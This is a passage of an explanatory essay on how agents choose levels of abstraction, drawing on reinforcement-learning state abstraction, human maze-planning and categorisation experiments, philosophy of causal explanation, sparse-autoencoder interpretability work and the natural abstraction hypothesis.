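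Here the pond's rules supply the list of groupings, and the reward determines which one is used. At the bottom of the table, the reward has much more influence. For example, suppose a robot boat travels along a canal to a dock and uses fuel every minute. Being 100 metres away is worth less than being 10 metres away, so the first four tests keep the two positions apart. The last test merges every position before the dock into one group, because the best action in all of them is to keep going. This summary is very compact, but if the owner moves the dock, the boat can't work out a new route because it has no record of its position.

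An abstraction that reflects only where actions lead is larger, but the boat can use it for any destination. An agent that expects its goals to change therefore has a reason to learn more levels than its present goal requires. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, which also deals with these five types, suggests measuring reuse across goals by comparing how long an agent takes to find the best policy for a new task with and without information from an old one.

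### How people simplify a maze

People also seem to choose what to represent based on their goals. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) asked participants to steer a dot through mazes on an 11-by-11 grid. Each maze had a cross-shaped wall in the middle and seven blue obstacles, all visible while the participant planned a route.

Their theory is that a person plans with a subset $c$ of the obstacles, as if the others did not exist. The value of using a given subset is

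$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the best plan for the simplified maze, $U(\pi_c)$ is how well that plan works in the real maze, where each step subtracts one point, and $|c|$ is the number of obstacles in the subset. Thinking about an obstacle therefore subtracts as much as one extra step, and is worthwhile only if ignoring it would lose more than one point. Seven obstacles have 128 possible subsets, and the model calculates the value of each.

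In the first experiment, 161 people each solved twelve mazes and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The model predicted the ratings well. Among the 84 obstacles, those with more than a 50% chance of being included in the model were much more likely to have an average rating in the upper half of the scale.

Ho and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that people simply notice whatever lies along their route. They designed mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but determined which route was best. After each maze, 78 participants saw two obstacles and had to say which one had been in it. The model predicted how often they were right and how confident they felt.

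Memory might also reflect looking or moving rather than planning. In one control experiment, 88 people looked at the same patterns for the same length of time while doing an unrelated task. In another, 80 people collected "breadcrumbs" along paths that earlier participants had taken, so they made the same moves without having to plan them. The model still helped predict the planners' memories after the analysis accounted for what both control groups remembered. In a further version, obstacles stayed hidden until participants moved the mouse over them, and people looked more often and for longer at the ones that were worth including according to the model. The analysis also compared the model with ten other predictors, including standard search algorithms and distance from the route, and the model ranked first or second in importance on all nine measures of planning.

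This is good evidence that a person's plan affects which parts of a scene they represent. It doesn't explain how people find the right subset, since working through all 128 would be harder than planning with the whole maze. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people build the simplified version as they go. In the paper's model, a mental simulation guides where to look next, and the visual search adds objects the simulation is about to use. The model makes useful predictions even though it represents only a few of the objects.

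The maze experiments also used scenes that were already divided into objects. Every participant saw seven separate blue shapes and only had to decide which ones to attend to. Goals clearly affected that decision, but the experiments did not test whether goals affect how people divide a scene into objects.

### Foxes, rabbits and pegs

Choosing an explanation raises the same problem as choosing what to remember. In a 1981 example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, a rabbit lives among many foxes and one of them eats it. We could say the rabbit was eaten because it passed within reach of a particular fox, or because there were many foxes. Garfinkel, as quoted in *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, argued that the number of foxes explains why the rabbit was eaten rather than not eaten, while the encounter explains only why this fox ate it rather than another.

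Suppose each fox has an independent 2% chance of catching the rabbit during the year. With 100 foxes, the rabbit has an 86.7% chance of being eaten. Removing any one fox lowers this to 86.5%, but with only ten foxes it would be 18.3%. Anyone who wants to know whether the rabbit will survive should count the foxes, though a person tracking one fox's diet has good reason to ask about its encounter with the rabbit. An answer can also be at a different level from its question, as it is here, where the better answer to a question about one rabbit is about a population of foxes.

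The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an even simpler example. A board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole with one-inch sides. A cubical peg with 15/16-inch sides goes through the square hole but not the round one. Putnam held that the shapes and sizes explain this, and that a description of every molecule in the peg and the board would be at best a terrible explanation. He considered this judgement objective because a more general explanation is better at revealing laws.

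Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, replies that laws about small parts are also worth finding. Scientists who study why smoking causes cancer look for the harmful substances in smoke. Their findings would still explain why people get cancer even if those substances differed between brands, and even if smokers didn't want to hear the details. Sober says the molecular account of why Putnam's peg fits gives the true causes, though in more detail than Putnam wanted. He contrasts it with the suggestion that the peg fits because it is green, which fails because colour has no effect on the fit.

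There seem to be two separate standards. The peg and the board determine whether something is a cause, but how much detail to give may depend on who is asking.

### Causes that fit their effects

The philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed a principle that might make the amount of detail objective too. It says that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, which means that it includes enough to bring the effect about and nothing more. Suppose a trainer has taught a pigeon called Sophie to peck only at red targets, and she pecks at a scarlet one. "The target was scarlet" seems too specific as an explanation, because any other red would have had the same effect. "The target was coloured" is too broad, because Sophie would not have pecked at a blue one.

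In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, Yablo defines a proportional cause in terms of *screening off*. One possible cause screens off another if the effect would still have happened had the first occurred without the second. Being red screens off being scarlet, since Sophie would have pecked at a target that was red but not scarlet. Yablo regards a more general condition as part of a more specific one, so being red is part of being scarlet. A proportional cause must screen off anything more specific that contains it, and none of its own parts may screen it off. Being scarlet is not proportional to the pecking because being red, which is part of it, screens it off.

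If proportionality is a strict condition for being a cause, it rules out too much. Suppose a quantity $Y$ takes the value 6 when $X$ is 3 and also when $X$ is 22. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober pointed out that it would be odd to deny that $X = 3$ caused $Y = 6$ merely because 22 would have worked as well. In The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), the philosopher James Woodward accepts this and makes proportionality a matter of degree. A causal claim can be faulty because it asserts a dependence that does not exist, such as "any coloured target makes Sophie peck", or because it leaves out a dependence that it should include. "The scarlet colour made Sophie peck" has only the second fault, because it does not convey that other reds would also have worked. It can still be true, but "the red colour made Sophie peck" is better.

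On Woodward's *interventionist* account, one variable causes another if, in some circumstances, an ideal experiment that changed the first would change the second. This connects explanation to a fairly common purpose, controlling what happens. Someone who knows that Sophie pecks at red targets can get her to peck with a crimson or cherry one, but couldn't be sure either would work if they knew only that she pecks at scarlet.

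### Which variables are allowed?

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, objects that proportionality chooses a level only after someone restricts the variables. Woodward's formal version requires, in effect, a one-to-one match between the values of the cause and those of the effect. A variable with the values "red" and "not red" meets this condition, because Sophie pecks at red and not at other colors. A variable whose only values are "scarlet" and "cyan" also meets it, because she pecks at scarlet and not at cyan. The formal version therefore gives no reason to prefer the first variable.

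Requiring the cause's values to cover every relevant circumstance would rule out the scarlet-or-cyan variable, but it would also make explanations too broad. Sophie might also peck if somebody offered her food, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her brain, so one value of the variable would have to be "a red target, or food, or tickling, or electrical stimulation". Similarly, instead of explaining a shortage of rabbits by a rise in the number of foxes, ecologists would have to say that there were more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or an outbreak of rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens. No ecologist would give such an explanation, because it gives so little information about what actually happened.

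Preferring causal relationships that hold under many background conditions does not solve the problem either. Seeing red makes Sophie peck only if there is light, so we can make the relationship hold more widely by replacing "a red target" with "a red target in good light", then adding the conditions for food and everything else. The relationship then never fails, but the resulting variable is enormous and even less useful as an explanation.

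Fixing the contrast beforehand solves only part of this problem. *Should Explanations Omit the Details?* notes that "scarlet rather than maroon" fails to explain why Sophie pecked, while "scarlet rather than turquoise" succeeds, although both give the same detail about the actual target. Likewise, giving the positions of 200 foxes, rather than of nine foxes, does explain why the rabbit was eaten. The paper divides an explanation into a *base*, which states the facts, and a *link*, which states a rule connecting them to the result. If Bob's cough annoyed a conductor, the best explanation combines a specific base, "Bob coughed", with a general link, "if anyone coughs, the conductor gets annoyed", so that each part is as informative as possible. But this view implies that adding which hand held the cup of hemlock would improve an explanation of Socrates' death, and that adding unrelated alternatives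 to a true link would too. The paper attributes our dislike of such additions to the rules of polite conversation and the limits of our minds.

Proportionality can also favour causes that are too general, even when those causes do not join unrelated things together. According to *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, a survey of the debate, "Lucy dropped that rock" seems at least as good an explanation for a flattened sandcastle as "some object with enough momentum hit it". The survey also reports that Woodward later stopped requiring a cause to leave out distinctions that make no difference to the effect. This version of proportionality allows coarse variables but does not require them, and a complete physical description would satisfy it best. Woodward then defends higher levels on the grounds that nobody ever has such a description, so the best available explanation is always a coarser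 one.

Franklin-Hall sees two ways to restrict the variables. We can allow only properties that are natural in some deep sense, or we can appeal to human interests or abilities. The philosopher John Campbell, for example, prefers variables that we can control. We can change what people do much more easily by talking to them than by adjusting their neurons, which gives us a reason to explain their behaviour psychologically.

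The tests for candidate abstractions could make the first option more exact. The variable that combines foxes, floods, hunters, influenza and earthquakes is far from closed, because we can predict much better whether the condition will last if we know which of these things happened. A flood may be over in a week, while a large fox population can persist for years. The number of foxes is much closer to being closed. The tests can therefore exclude some of Franklin-Hall's strangest variables without relying on what anybody finds interesting. They may not always match scientists' choices, though, and closure sometimes admits useless groupings, such as the diagonal one for the perch.

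### Does a fixed question have one right level?

Simple arithmetic shows what the agent with one bit of memory should store, apart from ties, once we know the lake's probabilities and the share of questions about region 7. Someone with no interest in oxygen would get the same result. Similarly, the information bottleneck gives every summary a definite score once we fix $X$, $Y$, their probabilities and $\beta$. More than one summary can be best, though, and Tishby and colleagues note that their procedure for finding a summary may not always end at the same one.

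However, the relevance variable already determines which outcomes count as different. When the angler asks whether a fish will take the bait, every kind of bite counts as the same outcome. If the angler needed to predict how hard the fish would pull, pike and perch might have to be separate at a much lower $\beta$, because a large pike pulls much harder than a perch. The question therefore partly determines the level. The rabbit example shows that the level of the best answer also depends on how foxes and rabbits behave.

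Everyday questions also leave out much of what the calculations need. Someone who asks "Why are there so few rabbits?" has not said which other circumstances to consider, how much detail is worth having or what they might do with the answer. A gamekeeper and an insurer who agree on all the facts can therefore choose different levels. The gamekeeper, thinking only of ordinary years, may settle on the number of foxes, while the insurer, who has to allow for floods and disease, uses a broader category of losses.

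## Which levels people and trained models use

Even with no particular goal in mind, people nearly all describe a thing at the same level. Someone who sees a collie run across a road will usually call it a dog, although "animal", "mammal" and "collie" are just as true. In Ho and colleagues' mazes, people's plans determined which obstacles they represented, but people call the animal a dog without any plan, so it is hard to explain their choice of level by goals alone.

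### The basic level

Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, studied nine families of names, each with three levels, such as furniture, chair and kitchen chair. They gave 200 students a minute and a half per name to list the attributes of the thing it stands for. Twenty students saw each name, and an attribute counted if at least six of them listed it. These are the average counts for five of the families:

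| Example | General name | Middle name | Specific name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture, chair, kitchen chair | 3 | 9.0 | 10.3 |
| Clothing, shirt, dress shirt | 3 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| Vehicle, car, sports car | 4 | 8.7 | 11.2 |
| Fish, trout, rainbow trout | 6 | 8.7 | 9.3 |
| Bird, sparrow, song sparrow | 11 | 14.7 | 15.3 |

Going from furniture to chairs, tables and lamps adds six shared attributes, and going on to kitchen chairs adds about one. Rosch and colleagues call the level reached by the larger increase the *basic level*, the most general level at which the members of a category still have a lot in common. For living things, this level was more general than anthropologists' work on plant names had suggested. The students knew eleven attributes of birds in general and could add only a few for sparrows, so their basic level was "bird".

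Other measures gave the same level. When students described the movements they make with an object, they agreed on one movement for furniture, about twelve for chairs, tables and lamps, and about as many for particular kinds of these. In another test, 45 students heard a name and then confirmed that it fitted a picture. They took 535 milliseconds with basic names, 591 with general ones and 659 with specific ones.

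The naming experiment is the clearest evidence of which level people use by default. Students wrote names under 54 pictures, with ten students naming each picture. Even students whose pack contained pictures that only specific names could fully tell apart gave basic names 530 times out of 540. A limited vocabulary does not explain this, because other students from the same population made no mistakes with the general names and few with the specific ones, except those for trees and fish.

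Three-year-olds already match things more reliably by a narrow category such as "cat" than by a broad one such as "animal". When asked which two of three pictures showed the same kind of thing, they were right 99% of the time if the pair were, for example, two cats. They were right 55% of the time if the pair were a cat and a dog, which match only as animals. Guessing would have been right 33% of the time.

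Rosch and colleagues explain the basic level by how attributes cluster in the world. Wings occur with feathers much more often than with fur, regardless of anyone's purposes. People can overlook or exaggerate such clusters, but "Human knowledge cannot provide correlational structure where there is none." This is close to the shared-candidates reply, with the qualification that the attributes a creature can notice depend on its senses and body, so a dog's categories presumably rely much more on smell.

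### A formula for the best level

Two obvious ways of scoring categories fail. Scoring by how reliably a feature indicates the category always favours the most general one, since a thing with wings is at least as likely to be an animal as to be a bird. Scoring by how reliably the category indicates its features tends to favour the most specific one, since a robin is more certain to fly than a bird in general.

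Corter and Gluck (1992), in *Explaining Basic Categories*, combine the two considerations in a score called *category utility*:

$$CU(c) = P(c)\sum_f \left[P(f \mid c)^2 - P(f)^2\right]$$

Here $P(c)$ is the share of things that belong to category $c$, and $P(f)$ is the share that have feature $f$. The squares come from assuming that people match their guesses to the odds, as they tend to do. If 60% of newspapers have a picture on the cover, people would guess "picture" 60% of the time, and correctly guess it 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. Among tabloids, 90% have a cover picture, which gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. If a third of newspapers are tabloids, the category scores (0.81 − 0.36) ÷ 3 = 0.15. Black ink adds nothing to the score, because every newspaper has it.

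A 1983 experiment by Joachim Hoffmann and Michael Ziessler, which Corter and Gluck reanalysed, shows how the best level can change. Three groups of people learned made-up names for eight drawings, for pairs of drawings and for groups of four. Each drawing had one of two outlines, one of four symbols inside and one of four bottom edges. Someone who knows nothing about a drawing will guess one of its three features correctly on average (½ + ¼ + ¼ = 1).

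In one design, the two drawings in a pair shared two features and differed in the third. Knowing the pair therefore gives 2.5 correct guesses, a gain of 1.5, and each pair makes up a quarter of the drawings, so its score is 0.375. Knowing the exact drawing gives all three features, but each drawing is only an eighth of the set, and the score is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25. A group of four gives 1.25 correct guesses and scores 0.125. The other two designs arranged the features differently:

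| Design | Single drawings | Pairs | Groups of four | Basic level in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.38 | Groups of four |
| B | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.13 | Pairs |
| C | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0 | Single drawings |

The formula is right for B and C and gives a tie for A. The names and drawings were new to everyone, so familiar vocabulary cannot explain why the basic level moved, and the arrangement of the features was enough to move it. This is fairly strong evidence that the environment influences the default level, at least for things as simple as these drawings.

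Corter and Gluck also tried the formula on real categories, using attribute lists for fruit, furniture and musical instruments. The basic level scored highest in all nine cases. However, the comparison favored the basic level because they calculated features' overall frequencies within each family, and "fruit" can't score above zero if everything under consideration is a fruit. When they added an invented contrasting family to each, the basic level came first in only five of the nine cases, and "fruit" beat "apple". The highest-scoring level therefore depends partly on what other things are being considered.

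The formula also counts every feature equally. Corter and Gluck defend this on the grounds that a person's needs change, so it is useful to know about nearly all of a thing's features. In the terms of the information bottleneck, the relevance variable is then everything one might later want to know about the thing. Category utility is a sensible score for someone who can't predict what they will need to know. Someone who can predict this would give some features more weight, a simple extension that Corter and Gluck mention, and might then do better with another level.

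### What experts see

One of Rosch's participants had been an airplane mechanic. Most of the students listed a few attributes that all airplanes share, but he could list many more that differed between types. He also pictured airplanes from below, with their engines, while other people pictured them from the side or above.

Category utility can account for this kind of shift. An expert on the drawings in design B might learn to see extra features, each of which is different on all eight drawings. Each extra feature adds 7/64 to the score of a single drawing but only 6/64 to that of a pair. Pairs start 8/64 ahead, so single drawings score higher once the expert knows more than eight extra features. The best level shifts because the expert has more to predict about the same drawings.

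Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, tested twelve dog experts and twelve bird experts, all with at least ten years' experience. Each group served as novices on the other's subject. The dog experts listed an average of 8.2 attributes (behaviours, body parts, colours and sizes) for "bird" and only 5.9 new ones for a species such as the robin. The bird experts listed an average of 8.0 for both.

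In a second experiment, the participants named pictures as fast as they could. Bird experts used the species name for 74% of the birds, and dog experts used the breed name for 40% of the dogs. Outside their own subjects, the experts used such specific names only 21% of the time. A third experiment measured how many milliseconds they took to confirm that a name fitted a picture:

| Participants and pictures | Specific name | "Dog" or "bird" | "Animal" |
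|---|---|---|---|
| Bird experts, birds | 635 | 616 | 704 |
| Bird experts, dogs | 731 | 638 | 665 |
| Dog experts, dogs | 608 | 630 | 753 |
| Dog experts, birds | 824 | 737 | 826 |

Experts were about as quick with specific names as with basic ones in their own subject, and much slower outside it.

The two kinds of expert in the naming test differed even though both had spent years on their subject. Tanaka and Taylor suggest that the gap comes from what the experts do. Birdwatchers practise identifying species at a glance, while dog experts mostly handle, train and breed one or two breeds, and only one of the dog experts had worked directly with the breeds in the pictures. If this is right, a person's usual activities can set the level they use by default, even in an experiment. But bird species and dog breeds differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of goals.

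Tanaka and Taylor don't think experts acquire a second basic level. Even for experts, "dog" is still the most general category whose members have similar shapes. On this reading, the available levels stay the same, but experts learn more about one of them and use it more readily. Whole communities may do the same. Tanaka and Taylor cite fieldwork in which Tzeltal Maya people identified plants at the level of "oak", where American students would use "tree".

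### Image models and human similarity

All these participants had human senses and bodies, so their agreement is weak evidence of what other learners would do. Neural networks are less like us, though many learn from labels and text that people wrote.

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) asked 473 people to pick the odd one out from sets of three pictures. Some sets contained broadly different things, some contained things from a single category, and some tested whether people noticed the boundary of a category. A network can do the same task because it represents each picture as a long list of numbers. The two pictures with the most similar lists form the pair, and the third is the odd one out.

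The table shows how often networks chose the same picture as most people did. Guessing would give 33%. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| Type of judgement | Networks as first trained | After retraining | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| At a category's boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

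The lowest scores in the top two rows belong to a network that had learned to sort pictures into labelled classes. It barely beat guessing on broad categories, yet classifiers did about as well as people at the boundaries of categories. This fits their training, because the usual penalty for a wrong label doesn't depend on how far apart the two classes are, so nothing in it particularly pushes a classifier to place lizards closer to birds than to cabbages. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that one network's representations of lizards were close to those of some plants and fruit, because the pictures had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. The training task seems to have made one level matter more than the rest for these networks, as a question does for a person.

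DINOv1, a network trained on images without labels, reached 63% within categories, close to the human figure. So a network can come to agree with people about fine distinctions without being given the categories.

To retrain the networks, Muttenthaler and colleagues first took SigLIP, a network that had learned from pictures and their captions, and adjusted its representations to fit people's judgements about 1,854 objects. They used the adjusted network to sort a large collection of photographs into clusters, then drew sets of three photographs, two from one cluster and one from another. They trained the other networks to reproduce the adjusted network's similarities between the photographs in each set. The retrained networks also became better at learning a new category from a single labelled picture in 32 of 40 tests.

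The adjustment to SigLIP was linear, so it could stretch, shrink or recombine the directions in which the representations varied, but couldn't add information about a picture. SigLIP must therefore have learned much of what it takes to match people's judgements before the adjustment, but its default distances gave that information too little weight. In other words, SigLIP had learned a level that it didn't use by default. The same may be true of the other networks, though their retraining changed all their internal settings and could also have taught them something new.

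After retraining, the networks' representations resembled one another much more. People's judgements supplied the common structure, so this isn't evidence that networks converge by themselves. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two general-purpose models that Google has since replaced. Both roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better original networks.

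### Features that split

Distances between pictures mix together everything a network has learned. To find individual concepts, researchers often use the sparse autoencoder, the tool with which Kirchner tested condensation. It takes the list of numbers $x$ that represents a network's activity at some point and converts it into a longer list $f$, most of which is zero, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from $f$:

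$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps the entries of $f$ from being negative and sets many of them to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$ to make this total small:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding $x$, and $S(f)$ is a penalty that grows as more entries of $f$ are active. Each entry is a feature, and people work out what it represents from the texts that activate it. The researcher has to choose the number of entries, called the *dictionary size*.

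Changing that number changes the concepts. In one well-known case, a small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters, and a larger dictionary had three in its place, for letters, digits and encoded text. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses sets to define this *feature splitting*. The broad feature $\theta$ is approximately the union of narrower features $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_r$ that hardly overlap, so $\theta \approx \theta_1 \cup \dots \cup \theta_r$.

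*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a large enough dictionary would list the network's true features, as some researchers had hoped. In the paper, a set of features is canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further. Most of the tests used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, with eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features.

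One test of whether a dictionary is complete is to add features to it from a larger dictionary. A feature that lowers the error in rebuilding the network's activity adds information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that raises the error mostly duplicates what was already there. A dictionary of 1,536 features had 657 without a close match in a dictionary of 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". Larger dictionaries therefore add new concepts as well as dividing up old ones.

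Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first to test whether those features could be divided further. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into features for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Another language model, given only descriptions of such components, picked the feature they came from out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

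Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and each shape, uses two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, so it uses only one, which lowers the penalty for active features. But "blue square" combines two groupings that cut across each other, whereas "base64 digit" is a finer level within one grouping. A bigger dictionary can therefore change the kind of concept its features represent, as well as the level.

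Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit their task. They leave open whether canonical features exist. Their second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variation in the features it analysed, and both language models they studied were small. An autoencoder's features are also chosen because they are good for rebuilding a network's activity, and the network may not compute with them. Splitting is therefore weak evidence about which levels networks use, although it is good evidence that they learn distinctions at several levels.

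### Keeping the broad features

A penalty on active features can also damage a hierarchy. Every comma is a punctuation mark, so an accurate dictionary would activate both the "comma" and "punctuation" features at each comma. But if the comma feature already includes what punctuation marks have in common, it can represent a comma by itself at a lower penalty. The punctuation feature then activates for all punctuation except commas, an effect researchers call *absorption*.

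*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes training nested groups of features as a remedy. The first few features must rebuild the network's activity as well as they can by themselves, and so must each larger group that includes them, up to the full dictionary. This keeps the early features broad and lets later ones add detail. In a test on artificial data with known features, a standard autoencoder's broad feature switched off whenever one of the narrower features under it was active, and the nested version avoided this.

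*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, nested autoencoders had much less absorption and splitting than other designs and reconstructed the model's activity about as well. It also warns that nesting does not guarantee the same features from one training run to the next. This seriously limits their use for finding natural abstractions, because a concept that the environment favours should appear in every training run. Researchers also still choose the sizes of the nested groups.

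*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent autoencoder that builds the hierarchy into its features. Earlier methods treated one feature as a child of another if it was active only when the other was. By that test, a feature that is active nearly all the time would count as the parent of almost any other feature. Tree SAE adds a condition that ties parent and child together in rebuilding the network's activity. It was much better than existing autoencoders at finding parent–child pairs and did about as well on several other standard tests.

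### Hierarchies in language models

Another way to look for levels is to check whether a network's internal geometry reflects a hierarchy that people already use. Park and colleagues did this in 2025 for the final step of a language model, which turns its internal activity into scores for possible next words. They found that relations such as "a dog is a mammal" had a consistent geometric form there. Their method worked only for concepts whose names are a single unit of text in the model's vocabulary. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the search to intermediate layers and to longer names, such as "Babe Ruth", which falls under "baseball player".

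Such work is evidence about what the models have learned. If the geometry marks both "dog" and "mammal", the model has both levels, but we can't tell from that alone which one it uses to answer a given question.

It is also unclear how much these hierarchies reflect the structure of the world. One explanation, stated in the title of *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026), is that the geometry comes from which words appear together in text. People wrote most of that text using their own preferred levels. A language model that groups dogs under mammals may have learned to do so from us, so its agreement with people is weaker evidence for natural abstraction than the same agreement from a network like DINOv1, which learned only from pictures.

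### Do networks agree with one another?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, that the representations of AI models converge as the models become more capable. It resembles the convergence part of the natural abstraction hypothesis. Researchers usually test it by giving two networks the same items, or pictures to one and their captions to the other, and measuring how similarly the two networks represent the relations among the items.

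Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that making networks wider or deeper can raise these similarity scores even if the networks don't agree any better. The remedy is to shuffle the items, so that one network's "perch" might be matched with the other's "teapot", and compute the score again. Any similarity that remains can't reflect real agreement.

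With this correction, most of the apparent convergence in measures of overall structure disappeared. Items' nearest neighbours still matched across networks, even between pictures and text, but the distances to those neighbours did not. Taken at face value, this means that networks share fine-grained similarities, such as that between a perch and a roach, but not a broad arrangement of fish, birds and trees. This would fit the low scores Muttenthaler and colleagues found for broad categories.

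*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes that reading because the earlier comparison changed both the scale and what was measured. The local measures depended on which items were related, while the global ones also depended on distances. Two networks might both link perch to pike, pike to heron and heron to oak, for example, but give those links different lengths. When the paper measured relations and distances separately, the pattern of relations converged both locally and across the whole collection, and convergence generally increased with the networks' capability. The more closely distances had to match, the weaker the convergence was at both scales.

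The later comparison is better designed because it varies one thing at a time. If it holds up, networks come to share both broad and fine structure, but not an exact scale of similarity. That is compatible with the natural abstraction hypothesis, since two people can agree on what fish and birds are without agreeing on how alike they are. But distances affect which level a network uses by default. Two networks could learn the same levels and still choose different odd ones out if only one of them places a fish and a bird farther apart than two pictures with different backgrounds.

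## Does a shared set of candidates answer the objection?

Two networks can learn the same levels and still rely on different ones, as we would expect if the shared-candidates reply is right. But the reply could support several conclusions, and some require much stronger assumptions than others. A small game in Harwood's post *Abstractions are not Natural* helps show what the reply must assume.

The board is a six-by-six grid of squares, each black or white at random. A player moves a cursor one square at a time and can flip the colour of the square it is on. Player A scores a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half. Player B scores for white squares on the rim and black squares in the four-by-four block in the middle. Both players see the whole board, but each must use a program too short to store a separate instruction for each square. Harwood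 expects A to form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and B to form "rim" and "middle".

A's concepts don't help with B's. Eight of the 18 squares in each half belong to the middle block, so knowing which half a square is in gives no information about whether it is on the rim. The natural-latent test wouldn't have suggested either division, because the squares' colours start out independent and so have nothing in common to find. In this game, goals seem to create the players' concepts rather than select from existing ones.

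One answer in the comments on Harwood's post is to put both players on the same board. B's goal then becomes part of A's environment. A will keep finding that B has turned the rim white, so a concept of the rim will help A predict the board.

Wentworth answers that convergence requires goals that reward general-purpose abilities, and agents that develop those abilities. A 36-square game hardly rewards them. But he accepts that if capable, general-purpose agents ended up with different abstractions because they had different goals, that would be clear evidence against the hypothesis. An agent can always do without abstractions by calculating everything in detail, or use bad ones and make mistakes. Wentworth claims that reasoning which is correct and takes little computation uses the natural ones.

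Written out in full, the shared-candidates reply has four premises:

1. The environment fixes the candidate abstractions, whatever an agent wants.
2. There are few enough candidates to limit which concepts agents can have.
3. Capable agents take their concepts from these candidates.
4. Agents with different goals can represent each other's choices.

### Does the environment fix the candidates?

Even a strange goal may not produce new candidates. Suppose an agent cares only about where one particular molecule in a box of gas will be an hour from now. Wentworth has argued that the usual summary of pressure, volume and temperature is still the right one. Collisions magnify tiny errors so quickly that no feasible measurement of the molecules' present positions would improve the forecast, but the volume at least limits where the molecule can be. If the agent cares only about a very fine detail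 of the molecule's position, nothing it can measure helps, so it has no use for any abstraction of the gas.

Wentworth agreed in the same discussion that the candidates depend on what an observer can detect. They also depend on how we divide the system into parts, as the example of the lake's sensors showed. In the slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth presents it as an empirical finding that "we can pick the chunks so that the summaries are low-dimensional". This means that good divisions exist, but it doesn't follow that everyone would pick the same one.

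Jenner and colleagues illustrate the problem with two particles, but two perch that always swim close together show it too. If the parts are the positions of the two fish, we can roughly predict each from the other, and the pair's location is approximately a natural latent. But we can also describe the fish by the midpoint between them and the gap from one to the other, and physicists use both kinds of description. If the gap varies in the same way wherever the fish swim, knowing the midpoint doesn't help us predict it, so these two parts share no information.

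Wentworth replied that the local structure of our universe strongly favours one way of slicing it up. That claim has to allow for some reasonable quantities that aren't local, such as a centre of mass, which may combine particles that are far apart. But the perch suggest that locality is still a good place to start. An agent that begins with the two positions can discover the pair's location, because that is the information they share, while an agent that begins with the midpoint and the gap has no shared information to discover.

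Locality doesn't determine how large the parts are, so the environment determines the candidates only after we specify what an agent can detect, what it might do to the system and which sizes of part to consider. None of these is a goal, although an agent's goals may affect which instruments it builds.

### When every goal prefers the same summary

*Natural Abstraction*, a 2023 post by paulom, examines when agents with different goals would prefer the same summary. In its basic model, an agent compresses the state of the world into one of a limited number of signals, then chooses an action based on the signal alone. A summary is better for a given goal if it lets the agent do better on average.

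If we assume nothing more about the world, then for every way of grouping its states, some goal makes that grouping the best summary of its size. In Harwood's game, for instance, there are about 34 billion ways to divide the 36 squares into two groups, and each division is ideal for a player who wants one group black and the other white.

By Blackwell's theorem, one summary is at least as good as another for every goal exactly when the second can be produced from the first by discarding detail or adding noise. A record of a perch's depth and its end of the pond is therefore at least as good, for any purpose, as a record of its end alone. But if two different groupings have the same number of groups, neither can be produced from the other, so each is better for some goals.

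Goals can agree on more when agents have to pursue them through the same world. The post gives an abstract example, which we can picture as a machine that hands out prizes. The machine shows one of four colours and plays one of five notes, independently and with equal probability. For each prize there are buttons that match the colours and buttons that match the notes. The right colour button works 99% of the time, and the right note button always works. These are an agent's chances of getting the prize it wants:

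| What the agent tracks | Room for four signals | Room for five signals |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 99% | 99% |
| Note | 80% | 100% |

Whichever prize an agent wants, it should track the colour if it has room for four signals and the note if it has room for five. But the colour carries no information about the note, so two agents that want the same prize may track unrelated facts because one has slightly more memory.

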